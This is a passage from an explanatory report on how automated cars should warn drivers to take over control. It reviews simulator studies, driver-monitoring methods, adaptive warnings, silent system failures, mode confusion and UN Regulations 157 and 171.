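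The first row subtracts each interval from the average time drivers took to reach the wheel after the first message. With a three-second interval, the average driver was still reaching for the wheel when the second message began. With a nine-second interval, the average driver had already been holding it for more than three seconds and may have started thinking about something else.

Zhang and colleagues judged five seconds best, because drivers also rated their situation awareness higher than with three. But five and seven seconds gave much the same results, and the interval did not affect how smoothly people drove. The gain over the worst intervals was about 0.4 seconds, or ten metres at that speed. The road was otherwise empty, so even a poorly prepared driver could steer around the hazard safely. The participants were aged 19 to 26 and had driven an average of only 206 kilometres in the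 past year.

In a follow-up, *How to Determine the Time-Intervals of Two-Stage Warning Systems*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared an empty road with one carrying 20 vehicles per kilometre. Intervals of five and seven seconds again worked best overall, though the benefits of each interval varied with the traffic. Five to seven seconds is therefore a sensible starting point when a hazard is near. A planned exit leaves more time, so the best interval may be longer.

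### Smell as an early cue

A peppermint scent might make a gentler first stage than a chime. However, the scent has to drift to the driver's nose after the car releases it, so the car can't control when the driver notices it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, reported a small test of this problem. Eighteen people watched the road from a simulated car for at least 20 minutes per trial, with no side task. A beep then asked them to take over as the car approached a stationary vehicle at 90 km/h. In two of the three arrangements, an experimenter also sprayed peppermint scent by hand, either at the beep or three seconds before it. Equipment faults left 33 of the 54 trials usable, and only two people completed all three arrangements.

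| | Beep only | Scent released at the beep | Scent released 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the driver reported smelling it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 8 |
| Average takeover time | 3.8 s | 3.2 s | 2.1 s |
| Crashes | 6 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers reacted soonest when the scent came early, but the scent can hardly be the reason, since only two of those eight drivers reported smelling it. The takeover times come from only 6 to 11 trials each, and each arrangement used a different version of the driving scenario. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the timing of the scent had any effect.

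Their pilot test also suggests that neither timing gave drivers an early cue. Eight people in the pilot noticed the scent about three seconds after the spray. Scent released three seconds before the beep would therefore reach the driver at about the same time, and scent released at the beep would arrive after many drivers had acted. An early cue would need an earlier release and a sensor near the driver to check when the scent arrives.

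Scent also lingers, so the experimenters aired the room for at least five minutes after each trial that used it. A car could not withdraw a peppermint notice if the hazard cleared, or give another one soon afterwards. At most, scent could accompany a chime before a planned limit.

### Notices that come to nothing

A car is nearly always right when it announces an exit on the driver's route. Drivers may learn to take notices about uncertain hazards less seriously, because often no hazard appears, even when the car was right to give the notice.

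Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, checked video recordings of Lu's drivers for signs that they were preparing to take over. Every driver looked up after every monitoring request. They began to raise their eyes after 0.7 seconds on average, and those who prepared further moved their hands after 2.1 seconds and their feet after 3.2. How much they prepared depended on what had happened at earlier crossings. By the third crossing, all four drivers who had already had two takeovers moved one foot toward the pedals, but none of the four who had had only empty crossings did. A few drivers kept playing their game briefly after the request, or went back to it before the car had cancelled the request.

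Drivers with a foot ready brake sooner. At the second takeover, drivers whose foot was over the brake pressed it after 1.2 seconds, while those with their feet far from the pedals took 2.0 seconds. Groups of four are too small to show how strong the effect is, and part of the difference may be because careful drivers both prepare more and react faster.

These sessions were too short to show the effects of months of use. Two of every five monitoring requests led to a takeover, and participants in an experiment expect something to happen. If only one monitoring request in 50 led to a takeover on real roads, a new driver would have an 82% chance of seeing the first ten end without one. At 12 seconds each, the requests would also take about ten minutes away from reading for every takeover.

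Explaining the reason for a request may slow this decline. Zhang and colleagues cite research on collision warnings in which drivers responded more to an unnecessary alarm they could understand than to one with no visible cause. A message such as "Roadworks ahead, please watch the road" gives the driver something to check. The car should also clearly announce when the driver no longer needs to watch.

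Drivers can also trust the stages too much. On a third and final drive, Lu's participants got a monitoring request before a crossing, but when pedestrians stepped out, no takeover request followed, as if the sensors had missed them. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although the experimenters had told everyone that a takeover request would come only if the car detected the danger. All three had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel, and they said afterwards that they had been waiting for the takeover request. The other drivers braked about half a second later than they had after their second takeover request.

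Three crashes among 38 drivers are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 21%, and drivers may not react to a simulated pedestrian as they would to a real one. But the result is a good reason not to rely on monitoring requests to make up for poor sensors. Drivers may stop preparing if takeover requests rarely follow monitoring requests, or wait for a takeover request if one has always come in time.

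How many stages to use therefore depends on how early and how surely the car knows about the limit:

| Limit | Early notice | Prompt to look | Takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit | Yes, a minute or more ahead | Yes | Always |
| Heavy rain forecast on the route | Yes, saying that a request may come | Once the rain is close | If the road becomes too wet |
| Roadworks on the map that the car can usually handle | No | Yes, with the reason | Only if the car cannot continue |
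| Stopped vehicle detected ten seconds ahead | No | No | At once |

### A schedule for an exit 60 seconds ahead

Suppose the driver who is reading is 60 seconds from the exit at a steady 130 km/h. The car should already be in the lane nearest the exit, so the driver does not have to start with a lane change.

| Time to the exit | Distance | What the car does | What the driver should do |
|---|---|---|---|
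| 60 s | 2,167 m | Plays a soft chime, says "Exit in one minute" and shows a bar that slowly shrinks | Finish the paragraph |
| 30 s | 1,083 m | Plays the chime again, says "Please watch the road" and shows the traffic in each lane | Put the book down, look at the signs and mirrors |
| 23 s | 831 m | Issues the takeover request with a two-pitch chime, the hands-and-wheel picture and "Take over for your exit" | Take the wheel |
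| 19 s | 686 m | Makes the chime louder and faster, flashes the symbol and vibrates the seat | Take the wheel now |
| 4.5 s | 163 m | Starts the automatic stop and switches on the hazard lights | Take over if still possible |

The first notice comes 30 seconds before the driver has to do anything. The driver will probably go back to the book, which is fine, because the notice only has to keep the next signal from being a surprise. A car with reclining seats could also raise the backrest at this point. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulator raised the backrest from 45 degrees only when the takeover request began, so the seat was still moving as the driver tried to respond.

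The prompt comes just before the sign that announces a German motorway exit at 1,000 metres. The takeover request follows seven seconds later, the same interval as in Lu's experiment and long enough for drivers to take in the basic layout of the traffic. The hands-and-wheel picture should not appear before the takeover request, or drivers may confuse the prompt with the request.

A driver who acts ten seconds after the takeover request still has 13 seconds, or about 470 metres, to reach the exit lane. The car waits 18.5 seconds for a response, well over the legal minimum of ten. The driver has 25.5 seconds between the prompt and the automatic stop, about as long as the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took to resume control. Issuing the takeover request earlier would give slow drivers more time, but anyone who wanted to finish reading a page would have to do it with the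 seat vibrating, since the law requires the escalated signals to continue until the request ends.

No one has tested this exact schedule. A carmaker should first check the gap between the prompt and the takeover request, because the evidence for seven seconds comes from studies of hazards on the road ahead, not exits. Drivers who take the wheel at the first notice should not get the remaining signals.

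## Adapting the request to the driver

The schedule for the motorway exit is the same for every driver. It suits someone who is wide awake, hears the chime and can put a book down quickly, but the same person may be dozing an hour later, and another driver may not hear the chime at all. With an adaptive request, the car measures something about the driver, estimates how ready they are to drive, and adjusts the timing or the signals.

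Gomaa and colleagues distinguish two ways of fitting a car to its driver. In explicit personalisation, drivers choose from a list of settings, such as a stronger seat vibration. In implicit personalisation, the car infers drivers' needs from their behaviour, which requires sensors.

### What the car can measure

Regulation 157 already requires a Level 3 car to check continuously that its driver is available. An adaptive request needs more detailed information, such as how long the driver will take to resume control and which signals they will notice. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) surveys the measurements that researchers have used to estimate a driver's state, each of which can mislead.

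| Measurement | Sensor | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head position | Camera facing the driver | Where the driver is looking and when they last looked at the road | A driver can look at the road without taking it in |
| Eyelids | The same camera | Drowsiness and sleep | The eyes of someone looking down at a book can seem closed |
| Posture and hands | Camera, seat sensors, touch-sensitive wheel | How far the driver is from a driving position | A driver with free hands may still be half asleep |
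| Heart rate and sweating | Wristband or electrodes | Effort, stress or excitement | Both change for many reasons |
| Brain activity | Electrodes or light sensors on the head | Mental effort, sleep | Movement spoils the signal |
| Steering and pedals | The car's own controls | How steadily the driver controls the car | Most useful only after the takeover |

Attempts to measure a driver's state often fail, even in the laboratory. Gomaa and colleagues excluded one of the 33 people in their display experiment because reflections on the person's glasses hid their eyes. In a second experiment, they estimated mental workload from electrodes on the scalp, using a method that had worked for people guiding aeroplanes in a computer game. They concluded that the movements of driving had made the results unusable. Azimi and colleagues discarded the brain recordings of nine of their 38 drivers because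 the experimenters had collected them incorrectly. A car on sale has no technician to attach electrodes, so for now it has to rely mainly on a camera and on sensors in the seat and steering wheel.

### Turning measurements into a readiness estimate

The car reduces recent sensor readings to a few quantities, such as the share of time the driver looked at the road, their longest eye closure, and whether they are holding something. A model fitted to earlier takeovers uses these to predict, for example, how many seconds the driver will need to take over. A rule then compares the prediction with the time available and selects the car's response.

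A single readiness score hides which part of readiness is missing. A driver with a laptop on their knees may be wide awake, while one who has just woken may have both hands free. They need different help:

| What the car finds | What it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands busy | Time budget | Request the takeover ten seconds earlier at a planned exit |
| A film or headphones | Channel | Start the seat vibration immediately, not at the fourth second |
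| No glance at the road for several minutes | Display | Show the traffic in every lane |
| Eyes closed | Whether to hand over | Wake the driver and keep driving for as long as possible |

The car can decline to start automated driving when the driver already looks drowsy, and it can keep control when a driver grabs the wheel without looking up. Refusing is only sensible if the car has a safer alternative. On a quiet motorway it can pass the exit and continue to the next one, but if a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane, the alternative may be to stop in moving traffic.

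### Changing the time budget and the display

Gomaa and colleagues tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds on 37 people with an average age of 25. A simulated car drove itself at 70 km/h through busy town streets and along quiet country roads while they did a visual search task or watched for red dots. A message with a countdown then showed how long they had before automated driving ended. Nothing blocked the road, and they drove for about a minute after taking over.

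| Time budget | Average time left at takeover | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 8 s | 4.6 s | 3.4 s |
| 12 s | 8.3 s | 3.7 s |

Tripling the time budget from four to twelve seconds added only a second to the takeover time, so drivers left most of the extra time unused. They felt more rushed with four seconds, but the budget had no clear effect on how well they held their speed, how they steered or how much they used their mirrors. After a takeover, only about 4% of drivers' glances went to the mirrors, compared with over 7% when they had driven by hand throughout.

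The researchers recommend giving drivers a time budget of 12 seconds to take over in busy surroundings and 8 in quiet ones. Drivers found busy streets more demanding, but a longer budget did not clearly help them more there than in the country. The researchers also say that longer budgets improved lane-keeping in busy surroundings, but the lane-keeping test they report did not compare the budgets. The recommendation is sensibly cautious, but the experiment does not establish that adapting the budget to the surroundings works.

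Gomaa and colleagues draw a more doubtful rule from their display experiment, which compared head-up requests in the driver's line of sight with requests on a lower tablet screen. They suggest using the lower screen when a hazard demands a fast reaction, and the head-up display when smooth driving matters more. But drivers missed 15 of the 116 tablet requests and only 3 of the 116 head-up requests, and they steered closer to an ideal path around the hazard with the head-up request. Every request concerned a hazard, so these results contradict the rule. The only hint in its favour is that drivers on the faster country roads responded about 0.4 seconds later to the head-up request, a difference that could be due to chance.

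The researchers also sorted the drivers into two groups by their eye movements. The 14 whose gaze rested longer on the road missed 4 of 112 requests. The 15 whose gaze rested longer on the side task missed 14 of 120, and 12 of those 14 were on the tablet. The groups overlap considerably, but the result suggests that a camera could identify the drivers most likely to miss a badly placed request. A carmaker doesn't need to identify them if it puts the request in every driver's line of sight, because adapting a signal helps only when the best version for one driver is worse for another.

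*Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver's Cognitive State for Take-over Request* (Umpaipant, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, compared fixed alerts with alerts whose strength matched how distracted the driver was. Drivers in a large simulator met hazards such as roadworks and an animal on the road, sometimes while typing on a phone. The matched alerts cut response times by about 1.75 seconds on average. Drivers who were typing reacted fastest to strong alerts, which also led to higher sideways acceleration. Umpaipant takes this as a sign of more decisive manoeuvring, but it could equally mean rougher steering.

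Drivers found even the strong alerts only slightly annoying. If that held over years of use, a carmaker could use the strong alert every time. A driver who is typing would then always get it, whereas an adaptive car would give it only if it detected the typing. The main benefit of a milder alert is comfort for attentive drivers.

### How much depends on the road ahead

Azimi and colleagues tested whether the driver's mental load or the type of hazard has more influence on a takeover. Thirty-eight people with an average age of 28 each took over six times in a simulator, after a spoken request. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed vehicle in the left lane. Before the request, drivers had nothing else to do, held a conversation, or did a memory task that required them to compare each item they heard with the one two places earlier. The researchers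 then measured how long drivers took from their first control input until they had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard:

| Before the request | Pedestrian | Crashed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Conversation | 14.6 s | 7.7 s |
| Memory task | 15.1 s | 9.0 s |

This time varied by six or seven seconds with the type of hazard, but by about a second at most with the side task. Drivers also braked harder and less evenly for the pedestrian. Part of the difference between hazards must arise because a pedestrian standing in the road takes longer to get past than a vehicle in one lane. The pedestrian always came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they reached the crash.

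The body signals, heart-rate variation and skin responses, did not differ clearly between the two hazards. But the researchers took them from the automated stretches, when drivers could not yet know which hazard was coming. They also did not test whether any of these signals predicted how well a driver would take over. Side tasks reduced the number of skin responses but not the rate per minute, which suggests that some stretches were shorter. The experiment is good evidence that the situation matters more than a moderate mental load, but weak evidence about the value of body signals.

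A car can often learn about the road without measuring the driver. Azimi and colleagues suggest making the request earlier or more urgent for a moving hazard such as a pedestrian. A car that detects a pedestrian only when they step out cannot warn earlier, but it can give a monitoring request before the crossing. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment by Borojeni's group in which drivers responded quickly to requests on straight roads, but on curves responded more slowly to urgent signals than to less urgent ones.

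### Drivers who have slept

Drivers of Level 3 cars are not allowed to sleep, but some will. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before lay back in a simulated car in the evening. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep before the car gave them 30 seconds to take over. They took 16.4 seconds on average to take over (standard deviation 6.4 seconds). At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 600 metres in 16.4 seconds.

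If their times were skewed like the illustrative distribution used earlier for ordinary takeovers, about 87% would exceed the ten seconds that Regulation 157 makes a car wait. That may overstate the problem on a motorway, because the road in the simulator was empty and the drivers knew they had 30 seconds. But it may also understate it, because the average appears to include drives in which people were already awake when the request came.

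The researchers recorded drivers' brain waves and heart rates. During the takeover, drivers who woke from stage 2 sleep or deeper had nearly twice as much slow "delta" brain activity, a sign of sleepiness, as those who were already awake. Their hearts also beat about 9.5 times a minute faster in the first 30 seconds of driving. Across all the drives, people who felt sleepier had faster heart rates. The researchers attribute the fast heartbeat to the stress of having to act at once. A car that used a fast heartbeat as a sign of alertness would rate some of its sleepiest drivers as the most ready. A record of eye closures over the past few minutes would be a better guide.

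An earlier analysis of these drives by the same group found that people made more driving errors after waking from stage 2 or 3 sleep. Takeover times rose most after stage 1, the lightest sleep, so a designer who looked only at takeover time would underestimate the danger of deeper sleep.

Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in an incident that investigators attributed mainly to grogginess after sleep. A car at 130 km/h covers 32.5 kilometres in 15 minutes, so it can give that much notice only before a planned limit.

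The brain-wave differences were no longer clear 30 seconds after the takeover, so a few minutes may be enough for a simple motorway exit, but nobody has tested this on a busy road. It is better to respond to the driver's first long eye closures, before deeper sleep. The legal check alone may take up to 45 seconds to trigger a request.

### Age, memory and experience

In most takeover experiments, the next lane is empty and almost everyone avoids the hazard. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 in a harder situation. The drivers read a text on a side screen while a simulated car travelled at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then moved over, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, and the car requested a takeover. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds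 after the request.

Fifty of the 113 drivers crashed, mostly into that first car. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, while 22 merged between them. Drivers who avoided a crash also recalled more of the surrounding vehicles and their relative speeds.

Before or after the drive, each person spent about 90 minutes on tests of attention, memory and coordination. The best statistical model used five of 15 measures, and age was not one of the five. Drivers were more likely to avoid a crash if they remembered sequences of positions well, could track a moving ball accurately with a mouse, and drove more kilometres a year. People who were good at ignoring distractions or stopping a planned response crashed more often, possibly because they had concentrated so hard on the text.

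The model classified 80 of the 113 drivers correctly, whereas predicting "no crash" for everyone would have been right for 63. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best of 32,767 combinations of measures using the same drivers.

According to Schnebelen and colleagues, two meta-analyses found that age explains only a small part of the differences in takeover performance. Their own study included nobody over 60, so it does not show how much time a 75-year-old driver needs. For now, age alone is a poor basis for changing the request, although older drivers should be able to choose an earlier one.

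A car cannot give its driver a 90-minute test, but it can reduce the need for the abilities that mattered. A display of the traffic in each lane can keep showing a car after it has entered the blind spot, so the driver does not have to remember it. The same display could be used for everyone and would help people with weak spatial memory most. Schnebelen and colleagues' review of earlier work found that experienced drivers take over no faster than novices but drive better afterwards, so a prediction of takeover time would miss much of the difference between them.

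### Drivers with hearing loss

More than 430 million people worldwide have disabling hearing loss, according to the World Health Organization. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* cites a study of 65,533 drivers of heavy vehicles in which 26.8% had some hearing loss. A takeover request that relies on a chime would reach many drivers with hearing loss late or not at all.

In the experiment, the 20 people wearing earplugs took over about as well as the 20 who could hear normally, but the requests used only sight and touch, so the earplugs blocked none of them. The researchers warn that finding no clear difference does not prove the groups performed equally. People who have been deaf for years may scan the road differently from volunteers wearing earplugs. In an earlier on-road test of 107 older people, those with moderate to severe hearing loss drove worse than the others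 when there were distractions.

Regulation 157 lets the touch signal start up to four seconds into the request, so at 130 km/h a deaf driver reading a book could travel 144 metres without noticing it. A car that always starts urgent requests with seat vibration avoids this without needing information about the driver's hearing.

Most drivers would find a vibration unnecessary in an early notice, when an exit is still a minute away, but a deaf driver needs a setting that adds vibration to every notice. The strength of the vibration should also be adjustable, since some participants could hardly feel the seat vibrate and others found it strong.

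### The case against adapting, and some replies

A consistent signal is easier to learn. In the experiment on hearing loss, drivers reacted fastest to the plain red circle, and the researchers suggest this is partly because it resembles warnings people already know. If a driver gets six requests a year and the car has three versions, the driver sees each version only about twice. Someone who changes cars would have to learn a new set.

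The best approach is to keep the signal fixed and adapt the time budget. A request that comes ten seconds earlier has the same chime, vibration and symbol, so the driver has nothing new to learn. However, drivers who usually have 30 seconds may respond too slowly when they have only ten. The car can reduce that risk by showing how much time is left, as the countdown did in Gomaa's experiment, and by using a calmer first notice only when there is time to spare.

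A car will also sometimes misread its driver. Suppose that in 1,000 requests, 20 drivers are dozing, and the car recognises 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the drivers who are awake:

| | Flagged as dozing | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dozing drivers | 19 | 1 |
| 980 awake drivers | 49 | 931 |

Only 28% of the flagged drivers are really dozing, which is acceptable if a flag only adds time, since 49 people lose a little reading time and 19 get time they need. If the car instead shortened the time budget for everyone without a flag, the one dozing driver it missed would get less time than in a fixed system. The rule for takeover-time predictions, to add time but not cut it, therefore applies here too. A similar rule works for signals. The car can add vibration for a driver who seems to be wearing headphones, but it should not remove the chime.

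A third objection is privacy. Most Level 3 cars will have a camera for the legal check, but that check looks back only 30 seconds, whereas an adaptive system may store a driver's habits, sleep and heart rate. European data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive. Insurers, employers and the police may want the data, and a stored readiness estimate could become evidence in a dispute over who caused a crash. A carmaker can process the images in the car, delete them at once and keep only the result. It can also leave out heart rate with little loss, because heart rate is so misleading after sleep. The camera should cover only the driver's seat, because passengers in the back can't opt out, while a driver can refuse to buy or use a Level 3 system.

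The case for adaptation is therefore strongest for timing before a planned limit, along with a few settings that the driver chooses. For the motorway exit, the car could vary the schedule like this:

| Driver | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and reading | Nothing: first notice at 60 s, takeover request at 23 s | – |
| Typing on a laptop | Every stage comes 10 s earlier | All signals |
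| Recently asleep | The car wakes the driver at once and gives a first notice at least five minutes before the exit. If their eyes keep closing, it drives past the exit and heads for a safe place to stop | The takeover request itself |
| Has chosen the hearing-loss setting | Seat vibration accompanies every notice | Timing, symbols and spoken messages |

The ten extra seconds and the five minutes are starting points for testing.

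## Warning a driver who should be watching the road

Drivers of Level 2 cars are supposed to watch the road. The cars give them warnings about the road. They also remind drivers about their own behaviour, because people who are not steering tend to stop watching.

| Signal | Trigger | What the driver should do |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | The car is about to hit something | Brake or steer |
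| Lane warning | A wheel is close to the lane line or crossing it | Steer back |
| Limit notice | The system is reaching the edge of what it can handle | Steer and control the speed by hand |
| Hands-on request | The driver's hands are off the wheel | Hold the wheel |
| Eyes-on request | The driver is looking away from the road | Look up |
| Direct control alert | The driver has ignored earlier reminders | Take full control at once |

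The limit notice and the direct control alert are the closest Level 2 equivalents of a takeover request, but the car does not have to wait ten seconds after either one.

A collision warning can also come later than a takeover request, because the driver should already know what is ahead. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 130 km/h, and its driver can brake at 6 m/s². To stop in time, the driver must start braking while the time to collision is at least three seconds. A driver who is watching and reacts within a second needs the warning at four seconds, while one who takes 2.7 seconds, the average in the takeover experiments, needs it at 5.7 seconds. If the car always warns at 5.7 seconds, it will also warn attentive drivers who were about to brake anyway. A car with a camera facing the driver can avoid this by warning earlier only when the driver is looking away.

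### When the car gives no signal

None of these signals can help with a problem the car has not detected. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, started from two real crashes in 2022. In the first, a Level 2 car steered itself off a motorway onto a curved exit ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down. The steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before impact, with no warning. The driver began to brake and steer 1.65 seconds later, faster than the average response to a takeover request, but still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. In the second, a car drove into a roadworks vehicle at night, also without warning.

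The researchers then drove two Level 2 cars from different makers into curves on a test track in Chengdu. The sideways acceleration in this table is the speed squared divided by the radius of the curve.

| Curve radius | Speed | Sideways acceleration | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 60 km/h | 1.1 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 250 m | 90 km/h | 2.5 m/s² | Left the lane | Stayed in lane |
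| 250 m | 120 km/h | 4.4 m/s² | Left the lane | Left the lane |
| 500 m | 90 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m | 110 km/h | 1.9 m/s² | Stayed, 8 cm from the line | Stayed in lane |
| 500 m | 120 km/h | 2.2 m/s² | Left the lane | Stayed in lane |

Neither car issued a takeover request, but both gave a lane-departure warning, which Li and colleagues counted as one. On average, the warning came 0.56 seconds before Car A left the lane and 0.47 seconds before Car B did. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in half a second. The lane-keeping assistance also switched off as soon as the warning sounded, so the driver lost the car's help just when they learned they needed to steer. Only a driver who was already watching the curve and holding the wheel could have used such a warning. A car with a map could have slowed down or warned the driver several seconds before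 the curve.

The cars did no better with stationary objects:

| Object in the lane | Speed | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 60 km/h | Warned and stopped | No warning |
| Overturned car | 60 km/h | No warning | No warning |
| Pedestrian, as if crossing | 60 km/h | Warned, did not slow | No warning |
| Pedestrian, as if walking along the road | 60 km/h | Warned, did not slow | Warned, did not slow |
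| Stationary car with a pedestrian behind it | 60 km/h | Warned and stopped | Warned and stopped |
| Stationary car with a pedestrian behind it | 100 km/h | Warned and slowed, could not stop | No warning |
| Traffic cone | 60 km/h | No warning | No warning |
| Cardboard box | 60 km/h | No warning | No warning |

In nine of the 16 cases, the car gave no warning. Car B stopped for a stationary car with a pedestrian behind it but did not react to the same kind of car without the pedestrian. An owner who had seen it stop once would reasonably expect it to stop again. The tests cover only two cars, neither with the laser sensors some newer models have, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

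Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds' warning for an obstacle and 1.87 seconds for a lane departure. Designers should not use either figure as a minimum. The obstacle figure adds the 2.72-second average takeover time from earlier research to the 1.40 seconds that were left when the test drivers stepped in. But about half of drivers are slower than average, and the test drivers had instructions to wait until two seconds or less remained. The lane-departure figure adds the same 1.40 seconds to Car B's 0.47-second warning, so a later warning from the car would have produced a lower requirement.

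### Misjudging who is driving

A driver can make up for a silent failure only if they know that watching the road is their job. Mode confusion is a mismatch between what the driver thinks the car is doing and what it is actually doing. It becomes more likely when one car offers several levels of automation.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed it on a public road in Gothenburg. Sixteen people drove a Volvo for about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h. They could switch on a Level 2 mode, which required them to keep their hands on the wheel, and at times a Level 3 mode, in which a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. The experimenters explained both modes beforehand.

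Five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, 11 times in all. In two of those cases they kept their hands near the wheel, apparently to test the car, but in the other nine they let go completely. Three people kept holding the wheel in Level 3, which is harmless but suggests that they could not tell the modes apart either. Another three accidentally switched Level 2 off by pressing a pedal and did not understand why it had stopped.

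Three drivers were also unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover request. Two of them had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to it, but it had switched to manual driving. A driver who makes this mistake may wait for the car to steer when nobody is steering. Kim and colleagues saw this confusion only after the first request, so experience probably helps.

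The sample is too small to show how common each error is, but Novakazi et al. (2025) report that many studies of cars with several levels of automation have also found mode confusion. In an online survey reported in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024), drivers had no single dominant idea of which mode a car should enter after they intervened. Carmakers therefore cannot rely on drivers to know the rule intuitively. The car should always enter the same mode after a takeover request and announce it with a message such as "You are driving. Steering assistance is off."

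More warning sounds may not be enough. Kim and colleagues cite an on-road study by Wilson's group in which drivers did not notice they had switched the assistance off, even though a sound accompanied the visual signal. They tended to notice when the car did not slow as they expected.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Level 2 has its own United Nations rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers what regulators call driver control assistance systems, and it came into force in September 2024. It requires the car to check both whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. These are the latest times at which a car travelling above 10 km/h may respond to a driver who looks away:

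| Time since the driver looked away | Distance at 130 km/h | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 181 m | Give an eyes-on request |
| 8 s | 289 m | Make the request stronger, with sound or touch |
| 13 s | 469 m | Give a direct control alert |
| 18 s | 650 m | Start an automatic stop |

When a driver lets go of the wheel, the car must make its first request within five seconds, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A sound or touch signal must follow within another ten seconds, and the automatic stop within ten more. A driver can therefore keep their hands off the wheel for at most 30 seconds. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) reports that the older rules allowed a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, after which the system simply switched itself off.

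To prevent mode confusion, the regulation also requires the Level 2 status display to look clearly different from that of any automated driving system in the same car. When the system detects that it is approaching a limit, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". If a front wheel starts to cross a lane line unintentionally at the system's limit, the car must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and warn the driver with a visual signal plus sound or touch. Cars that behaved like the two in Chengdu would have difficulty meeting that last rule.

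Silent failures remain legal, because no rule can make a car warn about a problem it has not detected. The system has to "aim to" detect its limits, and for any limit it cannot detect, the maker must convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. In practice, that argument depends on the driver paying attention. According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered.

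### Hands-off driving and the objections to it

The 2024 text left hands-off driving for later amendments, which soon followed. BMW won the first German hands-off approval under the regulation for its iX3 in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). In June 2026 the United Nations adopted a further series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The new rules let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must hold it on other roads. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would also let cars omit hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

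The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that drivers become less attentive as the assistance improves, while the law still holds them responsible for everything the car does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but raised a related concern that the hands-off and car-initiated features might bring assistance too close to automated driving. The Gothenburg drives give some support to this concern. The clearest physical difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is that Level 2 drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and a hands-off Level 2 car removes that difference.

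ETSC also thinks the time limits are too long. Mütze, its automation specialist, cited a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds away from the road at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He argued for a limit of two seconds, or at most 3.5. The 3.5-second limit is the normal one above 50 km/h under separate European Union rules on distraction warnings, which have applied to all new cars since July 2026 (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). At 130 km/h, a driver steering by hand may therefore get a warning after 126 metres of looking away, while one relying on Level 2 assistance may get it only after 181. The Level 2 rules are stricter in one respect, because they count a long look at the dashboard as distraction, whereas the general rules require cars to detect only looks towards the lap or feet.

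Letting a driver look away for five seconds is hard to defend at motorway speed. According to Mütze, regulators wanted to simplify the general limit, which allows 1.5 extra seconds in exceptional cases. The change made that exception the norm for drivers using assistance, which makes them the most likely to look away.

### How regulators and makers reply

The United Nations supports the regulation because it makes effective warnings compulsory and requires manufacturers to tell buyers about the system's limits, including in advertisements and at dealerships, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE*. CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, helped develop the rules and says they improve safety. Supporters can also fairly argue that hands on the wheel are poor evidence of attention, since some drivers have fooled older systems by hanging a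 weight on the wheel. A system that checks the driver's eyes may therefore monitor attention better, even if it allows hands-off driving, than one that only requires hands on the wheel.

The current dispute is over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it for the Netherlands in 2026 through a procedure for technology that does not fit the existing rules. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, explains that the applicant had to show that the system was at least as safe as the rules require. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It argues that continuous, strict driver monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance. Nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres with it in the Netherlands without any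 relevant incidents, and Tesla must report monthly instead of yearly.
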